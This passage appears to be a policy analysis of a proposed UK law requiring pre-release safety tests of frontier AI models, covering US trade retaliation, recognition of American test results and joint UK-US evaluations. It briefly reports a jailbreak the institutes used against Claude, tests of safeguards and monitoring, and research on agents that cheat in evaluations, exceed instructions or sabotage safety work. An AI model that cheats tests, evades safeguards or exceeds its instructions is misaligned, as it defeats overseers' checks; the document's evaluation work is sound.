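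Apple withdrew the feature from new British users in February 2025 rather than weaken it. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Trump likened the demand to what one hears about China. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, called access to Americans' data a serious violation of their privacy and asked lawyers to examine whether the demand complied with the UK-US data-sharing agreement.

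In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. The Home Office would not discuss the notice. In October the Financial Times reported that ministers had issued a new notice in September that covered only British users' data.

Britain therefore appears to have dropped the worldwide demand but kept a domestic version. The United States protected its own citizens' data but did not get Britain to end its demands on Apple. The immediate result for Apple's British customers was weaker protection, because the company would not offer them the feature.

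A testing duty could not be narrowed in the same way, because the unreleased model that AISI wants to test is usually the one Americans will use. But it would be easier to defend, because AISI would not need customers' private data and the developer would not have to weaken its product. Parliament would also set the terms in public, whereas secrecy made it hard for Apple to argue its case and for British ministers to explain theirs.

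### The risk for a testing duty

None of the US tariff threats described above concerns safety testing of AI models. US officials have objected to features of other laws that a testing duty might share, but predicting their response to the duty itself involves some guesswork.

| Feature of a UK duty | What US officials have done | What remains speculation |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches companies abroad | Objected to extraterritorial rules in the 2025 memorandum and in X's case | Whether they would object if the company sells the model in Britain |
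| It falls mainly on American firms | Accused the EU of treating American technology companies unfairly | Whether a threshold based on capability would satisfy them |
| It carries large fines | Announced a trade investigation the day after Google's fine | Whether they would retaliate before Britain fined anyone |
| It requires access before release | Asked developers in September to withhold models until US tests were complete | Whether they would use tariffs to enforce a similar request |

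Trump's public remarks suggest he would oppose a British testing duty. In September Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. A British law about models sold in Britain is not worldwide regulation. But *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Trump has also argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and a compulsory foreign test conflicts with that view. However, his administration restored AISI's voluntary access in October, so it does not object to every British test.

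Congress, by contrast, is moving towards more oversight of AI models. Democrats won both houses in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced by a Republican with support from both parties, would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process led by NIST to test and verify models (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

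These proposals are a long way from becoming law. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that a Democrat is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without its Republican author, which could make Republican votes harder to win.

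An American testing law would make it harder for the US Trade Representative to call compulsory testing unreasonable, but members of Congress could still object to a British test by arguing that one test by their own government was enough.

The likely scale of retaliation depends partly on how much the duty costs American companies. If five companies like the hypothetical developer in the earlier example each submitted three models a year, at £2 million a test, the total would be £30 million a year. If every test also delayed the British launch by eight weeks, the total would rise to about £237 million. In the 2021 tax case, the Trade Representative took the cost to American companies into account when setting the tariffs. Under that approach, testing early enough to avoid delays would leave little to retaliate against. But Britain sells the United States roughly £60 billion of goods a year,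 and a 100% tariff on those exports would be far out of proportion to the cost of the tests.

The US seems unlikely at first to impose tariffs solely over a testing duty. American officials would more likely add the duty to their complaints about digital taxes and online safety rules, and ask for concessions in the wider trade talks. The risk of tariffs would rise sharply if Britain blocked a leading American model or imposed a fine in the billions.

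The Act could lower that risk by basing the maximum fine on British revenue instead of worldwide revenue. The £180 million fine calculated earlier as a deterrent equals 20% of the hypothetical developer's British revenue, so a 20% cap would still deter refusal. The penalty would also be harder to portray as a claim on money earned in America. The Act would need a separate fixed maximum for a model that the developer never sells in Britain.

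Ministers could also consult the US government before the duty takes effect and offer to coordinate test dates. They should set the start date in the Act itself. If ministers could postpone that date indefinitely, American negotiators would have an obvious concession to request, and the duty might never come into force.

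## Accepting US test results in place of UK tests

Britain could avoid much of the cost of a testing duty, and some of the American objections to it, by accepting American test results instead of running its own tests. Governments already rely on each other's checks of radio equipment, medicines and aircraft. These arrangements differ in what each side accepts and whether acceptance must be mutual, and some would suit AI models much better than others.

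### Four forms of recognition

Under mutual recognition of test results, each country treats the other's findings as its own. The UK-US agreement on conformity assessment, signed in February 2019 to replace an EU agreement after Brexit, applies this to inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) rely on each other's inspections, so a factory that has satisfied one agency rarely needs a visit from the other, though each can still send its own inspectors.

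Under the same agreement, the UK and US recognise each other's testing bodies for telecoms equipment. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, designates American laboratories that can check a router against British rules, and British laboratories can check products against American rules. Passing one country's tests doesn't count as passing the other's. The arrangement saves manufacturers from sending samples across the Atlantic, but it only works if both countries have written rules for a laboratory to apply, and neither has such rules for frontier models.

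A country can rely on another country's test results or approvals without an agreement between them, as the UK does for medicines. Since January 2024, a company has been able to apply for a British licence by a shorter route if its medicine is already approved by the FDA or one of several other regulators that the MHRA trusts. The FDA does not accept British approvals in return. The company has to supply the foreign regulator's assessment report, and the MHRA aims to decide within 60 days, or 110 for older or more complicated approvals. The MHRA can still refuse the licence if it finds the evidence too weak.

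A legislature can also treat compliance with another government's rule as compliance with its own. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and meeting that standard satisfies the state's reporting rule. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying. The clause covers only incident reports, so the largest developers would still have to publish a safety framework under state law.

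A similar clause would help Britain with enforcement. A developer that gave CAISI a weakened model might face no penalty in the United States, where the tests are voluntary, but a British Act could make that a breach of British law.

Mutual recognition of test results would currently be hard to negotiate because the United States has little to gain from it. No American law requires a developer to pass a test, so American companies have no such requirement at home that a British result could satisfy. Britain's only realistic choice is therefore to accept American results unilaterally, probably through a clause like California's.

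### What the Boeing 737 MAX revealed

Aviation regulators rely on each other's work more than almost any other regulators do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose system then included Britain, accepted the aircraft without repeating most of the FAA's work. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

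EASA had relied on the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Britain would run a similar risk if it accepted a CAISI test without knowing which parts the developer had done or what the developer had changed afterwards.

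Britain closed its airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded the aircraft. EASA then insisted on reviewing Boeing's design changes itself, which it could do because it still employed engineers who knew how to examine an aircraft. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA. If the government closed AISI's testing teams because CAISI was doing the work, Britain could still withdraw its recognition of US results at any time, but it would have nobody to take over the tests.

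The FAA and EASA also had detailed standards and decades of experience working together. AI testers have neither, which is a reason to be more cautious about recognition than aviation authorities were.

### Whether CAISI's tests would qualify

These precedents suggest six conditions for relying on a foreign test. The test should cover comparable risks, end in a defined finding and come with the evidence for that finding. The body that runs it should be independent and competent. The country relying on it should be able to withdraw.

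The table compares the scope of the two institutes' work. CAISI's column relies mainly on NIST's description of its tasks.

| Risk | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tests models and agents | A named priority |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests models | A named priority |
| Ways round a model's safeguards | Looks for jailbreaks and attacks developers' monitoring systems | Has tested some products, including ChatGPT Agent |
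| Agents that exceed their instructions | Has tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for this | Not named, though it has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Within its remit | Not named |
| Influence on people's opinions | Has studied how well models persuade | Foreign influence through adversaries' models |
| Backdoors in foreign models | Can test models from any country | A specific task |

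US and UK testing overlap well on cyber-attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. NIST gives these only as examples of "demonstrable risks", so CAISI could add others, but the phrase seems to apply more to dangers that somebody has already shown. British ministers could accept American results for the first two rows of the table and leave AISI to test for the rest.

CAISI does not pass or fail the models it tests. NIST's description of its work mentions evaluations, guidelines and voluntary standards, but no certificate or pass mark. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that CAISI had tested its model even if CAISI had found serious problems. The MHRA can rely on the FDA because the FDA decides whether to approve a drug. CAISI makes no such decision, so British officials could use its report as evidence but would still have to judge the model themselves.

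The classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, which are not CAISI's own, only determine which models qualify for early review, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). They don't fill this gap, because a model that reaches the threshold may still be safe to release. There may also be no agreed way to define a pass for agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), pointed out that a test of whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

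Britain would also need to see the evidence, which has become harder to obtain. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the executive order. They also told it to remove its announcement of the May agreements, according to anonymous sources cited by the Wall Street Journal in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research.

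NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released after the reported instruction, so the halt was not complete. But GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, and Britain would mostly need reports on American ones. CAISI could send those reports to AISI in confidence. A developer appealing against a British decision would still want to see the reasons, and the British government might need American permission to disclose them.

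The most obvious weakness of accepting US results is doubt about CAISI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

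There is better evidence for the turnover of directors than for the new reporting line. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign as director after only days in the job. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. CAISI is also meant to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. If an unfavourable report would keep an American model out of Britain, its leaders would have a reason not to issue one, even if its testers were honest.

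AISI is not strictly independent either, because it belongs to a government department whose ministers want American companies to invest in Britain. But Parliament can question those ministers about a failed test, whereas it has no authority over officials in Washington.

The evidence of CAISI's competence is stronger. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has described it as capable of sophisticated testing. But it is very small. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. If each test occupied ten people for eight weeks, 30 people working on nothing else could complete about 19 tests a year. The five developers in the earlier example would together submit 15 models a year, which would leave little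 time for CAISI's work on standards and foreign models.

The right to withdraw is the easiest condition to meet, since Parliament would control it. A minister might still hesitate to use it, because withdrawing recognition would publicly criticise the US government. Making withdrawal compulsory once the tests no longer qualify, as California does, would remove some of that pressure.

CAISI therefore meets the competence condition fairly well and the scope condition in part. Its results could shorten a British test but not yet replace one.

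### How the American AI Security Act would change the answer

A bill now in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would create a compulsory American test. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had welcomed the June executive order as a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

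The bill would make the NSA the tester instead of CAISI. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to tell it about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace this review because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

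Each review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

If the legislation passed, Britain would be much closer to having a US finding it could recognise. The NSA's recommendations, with confirmation that the developer had followed them, would amount to a decision on whether the model could be released. But a model could also reach the market because the NSA had missed its deadline. Britain would have to distinguish between these cases, since a model released because of a missed deadline might have no finding at all.

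Testing by the NSA would also change how Britain got the evidence. The NSA's reports would probably be classified, so AISI might never see them. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, regularly shares intelligence with the NSA and might receive the results that way. But it would normally need the NSA's consent to pass them on, so a minister could know why a model was dangerous but be unable to tell the developer's British customers.

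A compulsory American review would make recognition more valuable to developers. If the NSA took the full 60 days and AISI then needed four weeks, the two tests would take 88 days. For the hypothetical developer described earlier, accepting the American result would avoid about £6.9 million in delayed British sales and the £2 million cost of the British test. If AISI tested at the same time as the NSA, recognition would save only the £2 million. Running the tests at the same time would therefore save the developer most of that money without Britain giving up its own test.

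The bill is with two House committees and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority in both chambers, but President Trump could veto it.

Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal year 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Members of both parties published the draft in June. It would solve much of the capacity problem, but CAISI's guidelines and standards would remain voluntary, so the draft would not obviously create a passing result for Britain to recognise.

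The draft would also have independent verification organisations audit frontier developers under the Commerce Department's supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Once Britain had written its own rules, it could approve some of those organisations to work to them, much as it approves American laboratories for telecoms equipment.

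### The case for leaving the tests to the United States

A frontier model's ability to write malware is the same in Britain as in the United States, so if American testers have measured it properly, a second test in London may add little. The second test also takes up engineers and computing that could go towards fixing the model, and the burden grows if every country asks for its own. The United States also has jurisdiction over the developers and holds secret information about weapons that it might not share with AISI.

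In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, made the best-known proposal for US-led testing. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, wherever it was built, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis described the plan as a "strong starting point" for shared international standards.

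The watchdog Hassabis proposes would meet some of the conditions that CAISI does not. It would set a pass mark and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Most of its board members would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But the companies under test would provide most of the money. To avoid that, Rasser, who also wants a compulsory American review, would fund it from the federal budget.

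Rasser also makes the most direct case for recognition. He wants Congress to create an agency based on CAISI, with fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding and written findings after each 30-day review. American allies would first recognise its security evaluations and later agree common test standards. He argues that most allied institutes lack the access, computing and security-cleared staff to review frontier models themselves. This argument is weaker for Britain, because AISI already has access to most of the models and a much larger budget than CAISI. Rasser accepts the criticism that CAISI is currently too politicised to be a credible regulator.

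Neither body exists yet. Hassabis told Axios in July that he hoped his would be running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on topics including standards for advanced models (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the members). A decision this year therefore looks unlikely.

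### The case for British findings

US officials test models to address US concerns, and the White House's stated priority in September was to secure US systems. British officials need to know whether a model can break into software that British hospitals and water companies use, and US tests might not cover that software. British officials may also want to accept more or less risk than the US government does.

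Britain would depend on the US government for test results as well as access to the model. If the US government restricted a model because its tests had found something alarming, it might keep the details secret for the same reason. A UK institute with its own testers could at least examine other models for the same weakness, and could tell when a US report was wrong or left something out.

The case for separate UK tests is stronger for some risks than for others. A model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent is the same in both countries, and few people are qualified to test it, so the UK could reasonably rely on US results once the US government can supply a written finding and the evidence. US results are less suitable for judging how an AI agent behaves, because small changes to the agent's instructions made a large difference in AISI's own simulations, and CAISI's remit does not name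 this risk.

The Act could permit partial reliance without committing Britain to it:

> (1) The Secretary of State may accept a foreign public body's test of a model in place of all or part of a test under this Act.
>
> (2) The foreign test must cover the same risk and the same version of the model, and must end in a written finding.
>
> (3) The Secretary of State must hold the evidence for that finding.
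>
> (4) The expiry of a foreign body's deadline does not count as a finding.
>
> (5) The Secretary of State may still require a test under this Act at any time, and must stop accepting a body's tests if those tests no longer meet these conditions.

The clause doesn't name CAISI because the centre has had three names in three years and Congress may give its work to another body. Not specifying a country would also help under GATS, because the EU or any other government could ask Britain to accept its tests on the same terms. Without subsection (5), a developer could cite the KBR case to argue that Parliament intended AISI to wait for the American result.

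A developer that relies on an American test should also be liable in Britain if it misled the American testers. Otherwise, it could choose the American test because misleading the testers there would carry no penalty.

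## What joint UK and US evaluations have done and could replace

AISI could also test a model jointly with the American centre. The developer would then avoid a second round of tests, and Britain would not have to rely on another government's result. They have published three joint evaluations, two of American models in late 2024 and one of a Chinese model in July 2026.

The UK and US signed a memorandum in April 2024 that covered joint testing, shared research, shared model access and staff exchanges, according to UK AISI's list of its posts. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). Before Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version and sent its results to US AISI, according to Anthropic's model card, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. By October, UK AISI had begun joint testing.

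### Two American models in 2024

The UK and US institutes ran their first full joint test on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a report 28 days after it. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December. They again gave the developer their initial findings before the release, and published a report 13 days after it.

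In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their testing time only as "a limited period of access", and they use similar words about o1. Both institutes tested pre-release versions of the models. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. It also had faults in how it used tools and formatted its answers, which the testers had to work around, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

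The institutes mostly divided the work. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the tests "separate but complementary". Each institute chose its own tasks, but both used similar software to run the models as agents. The table gives the main results, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets. A hacking task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

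| Model and subject | AISI | US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: hacking | 47 tasks, 32 of them private: solved 90% at non-expert level (82%) and 36% at apprentice level (29%) | 40 public tasks: solved 32.5% (35%) |
| Claude: biology | Did not publish its findings | Below human experts on three of five sets of questions |
| Claude: software | Solved 66% of engineering tasks (64%) | Achieved 57% of the best human improvement to AI models (48%) |
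| o1: hacking | The same suite: 79% (90%) and 36% (46%) | The same 40 tasks: 45% (35%) |
| o1: biology | Did not publish its findings | Below human experts on four of five sets |
| o1: software | 50% (67%) | 48% (49%) |

o1 did better than the upgraded Claude on the American hacking tasks, by 45% to 35%, but worse on AISI's non-expert tasks, by 79% to 90%. The gaps were small for tests of this size, and the three tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. Still, a minister who had seen only one set of scores would have reached a different conclusion about which model was the better hacker depending on which set it was.

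The institutes came closest to running the same test when they evaluated Claude's safeguards, a test they did not repeat for o1. AISI had developed a jailbreak against the previous Claude and shared it with US AISI. Both tried it on the new model, using harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection. AISI recorded whether each answer gave any relevant help, and 77.8% did. US AISI graded helpfulness from one to five, and at least half of the answers scored four or more. Both institutes found that the jailbreak worked, but because they used different scales, readers cannot tell from the published figures how closely the results matched.

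### A Chinese model in 2026

AISI's list shows no further joint evaluation for 19 months, until the institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3 a week earlier but had not yet published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only a selection of hacking tests.

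In one test, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was a simulated company network with 32 steps from the attacker's first foothold to the final goal. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected systems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

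UK AISI and CAISI present all of this as joint work without saying which institute ran which part. AISI had already built two simulated networks, so it probably ran the simulated network test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* credits CAISI with comparing American and Chinese models over time. If both attributions are right, the institutes had again divided the work.

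The assessment shows that the UK and US could still produce a joint result quickly. It is weaker evidence that they could do the same for American models, because no American company had to give access to an unreleased product, and the finding that a Chinese model trailed its American rivals was unlikely to upset the US government.

### How far one institute's score can be repeated

Before accepting CAISI's score in place of its own, AISI would want to know whether it would have got the same one. The 2024 reports provide some unplanned evidence on this. For comparison in the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) retested the upgraded Claude about a month after publishing its first results, and some of its scores moved by several points. Other parts of the two reports show how much a single choice by the testers can affect a score.

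| What differed | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each hacking task | o1 on the American tasks: one attempt, or at least one success in ten | 34.5% and 45% |
| Attempts at each harmful request | Claude under AISI's jailbreak: one attempt, or any of five | 77.8% and 97.8% |
| Length of each attempt | Claude on the American hacking tasks: 100 messages or 50 | A fall of less than 1% |
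| Rules of the software test | Claude in November and December | 57% and at most 49% |
| List of tasks | Claude on AISI's apprentice tasks: 14 in November, 13 in December | 36% and 46% |

In December, Claude could use up to 100 messages per attempt at the software test, up from 60 in November. But it had at most two hours of tool use, whereas the November limits would have allowed up to ten. The hosting may also have changed, because the first report lists Claude on Anthropic's own API and the second lists it on Bedrock, a cloud service. Several things changed at once and the test had only nine tasks, so nobody can tell which change lowered the score or whether the drop was due to chance.

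Results on individual tasks could change much more than the average. Both reports tested the same dated version of the older Claude. On one public hacking task, it succeeded in four of ten attempts in the first report and all ten in the second, while its average over the 40 tasks barely changed, from 25.3% to 26.2%. That task is an extreme example, but it is a good reason not to base a regulatory decision on one result.

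Scoring rules affect results too. US AISI rewrote some multiple-choice biology questions so that o1 had to supply its own answer, and the model's scores generally fell. Many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. An examiner could reasonably treat such an answer as a failure or as evidence that the model can apply the method, depending on the purpose of the test.

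A strict pass mark would therefore be risky. If a British rule had barred any model that solved more than 40% of AISI's apprentice tasks, Claude would have passed in November and failed in December. Scores also vary widely by chance. The o1 report gives a standard error of 7.6 points for a score of 35% on 40 tasks. If AISI and CAISI each used 40 different tasks of the same difficulty, their scores could plausibly differ by up to about 21 points by chance alone (1.96 × √2 × 7.6). A joint test on the same tasks would be much better at revealing a real disagreement.

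Even copying a score from a report can introduce an error. In the o1 report, the summary of the hacking results lists the model's score on AISI's apprentice tasks as 46%, but the detailed results list it as 36%. The institutes' shorter web summary also uses 36%, so 46% is probably a mistake. An official who copied the 46% figure would have recorded a tie between o1 and Claude.

### The international network's guidance

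Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), along with bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain now coordinates it, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In July 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on testing agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. A year later it completed its first guidance on evaluation practice.

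NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with tests that a computer marks automatically. It identifies several settings that can change a score:

- the wording of the prompt
- the effort the model puts into reasoning
- the number of attempts
- the company that hosts the model
- whether safeguards are on

The same model can have materially different abilities on two hosts, for instance because one stores the weights less precisely to save money. Answers can vary even when testers set the model's randomness to zero.

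The guidance's distinction between marking answers and obtaining them would help in writing a joint test plan. Two evaluators should always use the same criteria and the same grader, but they need not always obtain the answers the same way, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. AISI and CAISI could therefore get different scores from the same model without either making a mistake, if one had found a better way to bring out the model's abilities. For dangerous capabilities, British decision-makers should normally use the higher score, after checking that the model had not cheated.

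NAAIMES also gives practical advice on what evidence should accompany a foreign score. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of what the model did and how the grader marked it, and record the model version, host, exact test code and all settings. If CAISI supplied these records, AISI could rerun a sample of the tasks and look for differences.

The guidance leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These are a large part of AISI's work, and a British minister would have to decide on the interpretation. UK AISI says in its post on the network's Seoul meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), that members will turn to agents next. So far the network has agreed how to run the more routine tests, where recognition would be easiest.

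### How much the two institutes duplicate

The clearest duplication is in testing Chinese open-weight models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and AISI later published hacking results for the same model. Both institutes have also tested GLM-5.2. AISI concluded that the two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. This duplication places no burden on DeepSeek, but it uses staff and computing that the institutes could have used for other work.

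Joint testing did not necessarily end the duplication either. AISI also planned to run its own tests of Kimi K3, using its usual hacking tasks, once Moonshot released the weights, because the joint assessment had covered only what the hosted version allowed.

Each institute has also published work that the other has not. CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and AISI's list has no report on that model. AISI has published its own hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, its simulations of unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, and research on whether models would sabotage safety work. It has withheld other results, including the biology findings from both 2024 tests.

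There is too little public evidence to measure how much UK and US evaluations of American models overlap. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of publications contains only a handful of reports on named models. The only American models among them are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which CAISI tested with AISI. CAISI may have run almost the same tests as AISI on Mythos Preview, or entirely different ones. Developers don't publish the missing results either. OpenAI, for example, mentioned the institutes' evaluations in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

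This makes it hard to judge a developer's complaint that a British test would repeat an American one. The institutes could resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive by publishing which risks each had tested in each released model, and when. They could also tell the developer in confidence which tests they had both run. If the developer then shows that AISI is repeating a completed American test for no reason, AISI should drop the test.

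Some repetition is useful. AISI and CAISI both found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and in the 2024 hacking tests, the second set of tasks changed which model appeared stronger. But it is wasteful to make the same engineers set up two accounts and answer the same questions twice.

### How a joint test could count towards a UK duty

Under a UK duty, the developer would receive one request for access that served both institutes. AISI and CAISI would agree a test plan, share the logs and reach their own conclusions. The Act could allow this in a few lines:

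> (1) The Secretary of State may carry out a test under this Act jointly with a foreign public body.
>
> (2) One request for access may serve both bodies, but the developer must give access under this Act whether or not the foreign body takes part.
>
> (3) Before the test begins, the two bodies must agree which risks each will test and which tests both will run.
>
> (4) The Secretary of State must reach a separate conclusion about the model.
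>
> (5) If the foreign body withdraws or causes delay, the Secretary of State may complete the test alone.

The plan should use each institute's strengths. CAISI can draw on experts from other American agencies. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency reviewed records of the model's hacking attempts, and two other departments helped with biology. CAISI could therefore lead on chemical and biological weapons, while AISI led on safeguards and on agents that exceed their instructions. Both should run one shared set of hacking tasks with the same settings and marking, so that differences in method would not explain any disagreement in their results.

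Many of the tools and methods for this already exist. For the 2024 evaluations, US AISI adapted two public task sets to Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. The network's guidance builds on a NIST document about evaluation. Staff from the two institutes have also co-written a paper on analysing logs from such tests.

Subsection (4) is necessary because the institutes did not decide in either joint report whether a model was fit for release, and in both they warned readers not to treat the findings as such a decision. They also noted that judgements about which requests are harmful differ between Britain and the United States, so the institutes could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether its safeguards were adequate.

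A joint test would save the developer a modest amount of money and possibly a good deal of time. In the earlier example, a British test cost £2 million, including about £770,000 for engineers. If an American test cost the same, sharing the engineers would reduce the combined cost from £4 million to about £3.2 million, and dividing the tests would also cut the computing bill. Starting together would save much more if the British test would otherwise start only after the American one had finished, because the developer would avoid about four weeks of lost British sales, worth £6.9 million.

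### Whether developers and Washington would accept it

Developers have welcomed joint testing as something they chose to do. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes the test of Claude as part of the company's "continued effort to partner with external experts", and OpenAI used the same phrase about o1. Neither statement addresses a legal duty. UK ministers have not published a testing bill for developers to respond to.

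More recent agreements suggest that the companies are willing to work with both institutes. On 5 May 2026, AISI and CAISI each announced an agreement with Microsoft, with AISI's covering tests of high-risk capabilities. Google DeepMind also has arrangements with both. xAI has signed with CAISI, but AISI lists no partnership with it. A joint programme might give AISI its first contact with xAI, if xAI agreed to let CAISI share its access.

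Dario Amodei's principles and Demis Hassabis's plan for an American standards body, both described earlier, are the closest statements on legislation, but neither supports a duty enforced by the UK. A developer facing two compulsory tests would probably prefer to take them together. It is unclear whether joint testing would persuade a developer to support a British duty it otherwise opposed.

American officials have been friendly to shared measurement but have not committed to shared regulation. In a statement on the network's work, CAISI (2026) said that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for international approaches based on rigorous measurement. A joint plan could meet one of the White House's concerns, since American officials would see serious flaws at least as early as British officials would. But if the White House wants a period in which only Americans can examine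 a new model, as its September request implied, a joint test would not provide it.

CAISI might also object to compulsory testing. Its own access depends on voluntary agreements, and developers might share less with it if they thought it was helping to enforce a foreign law. Subsection (2) partly deals with this by making the British notice independent of anything CAISI has agreed. Before legislating, ministers could gauge CAISI's attitude by proposing a voluntary joint test of the next major American model, with a written plan of the kind described above. If CAISI refused, it would probably object to a compulsory test too.

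### What happens if one government withdraws

Either government can end a joint programme, and a policy change in Washington could end one overnight. Despite their memorandum, the institutes went 19 months without publishing a joint evaluation, and the White House suspended the 2025 technology deal within three months.

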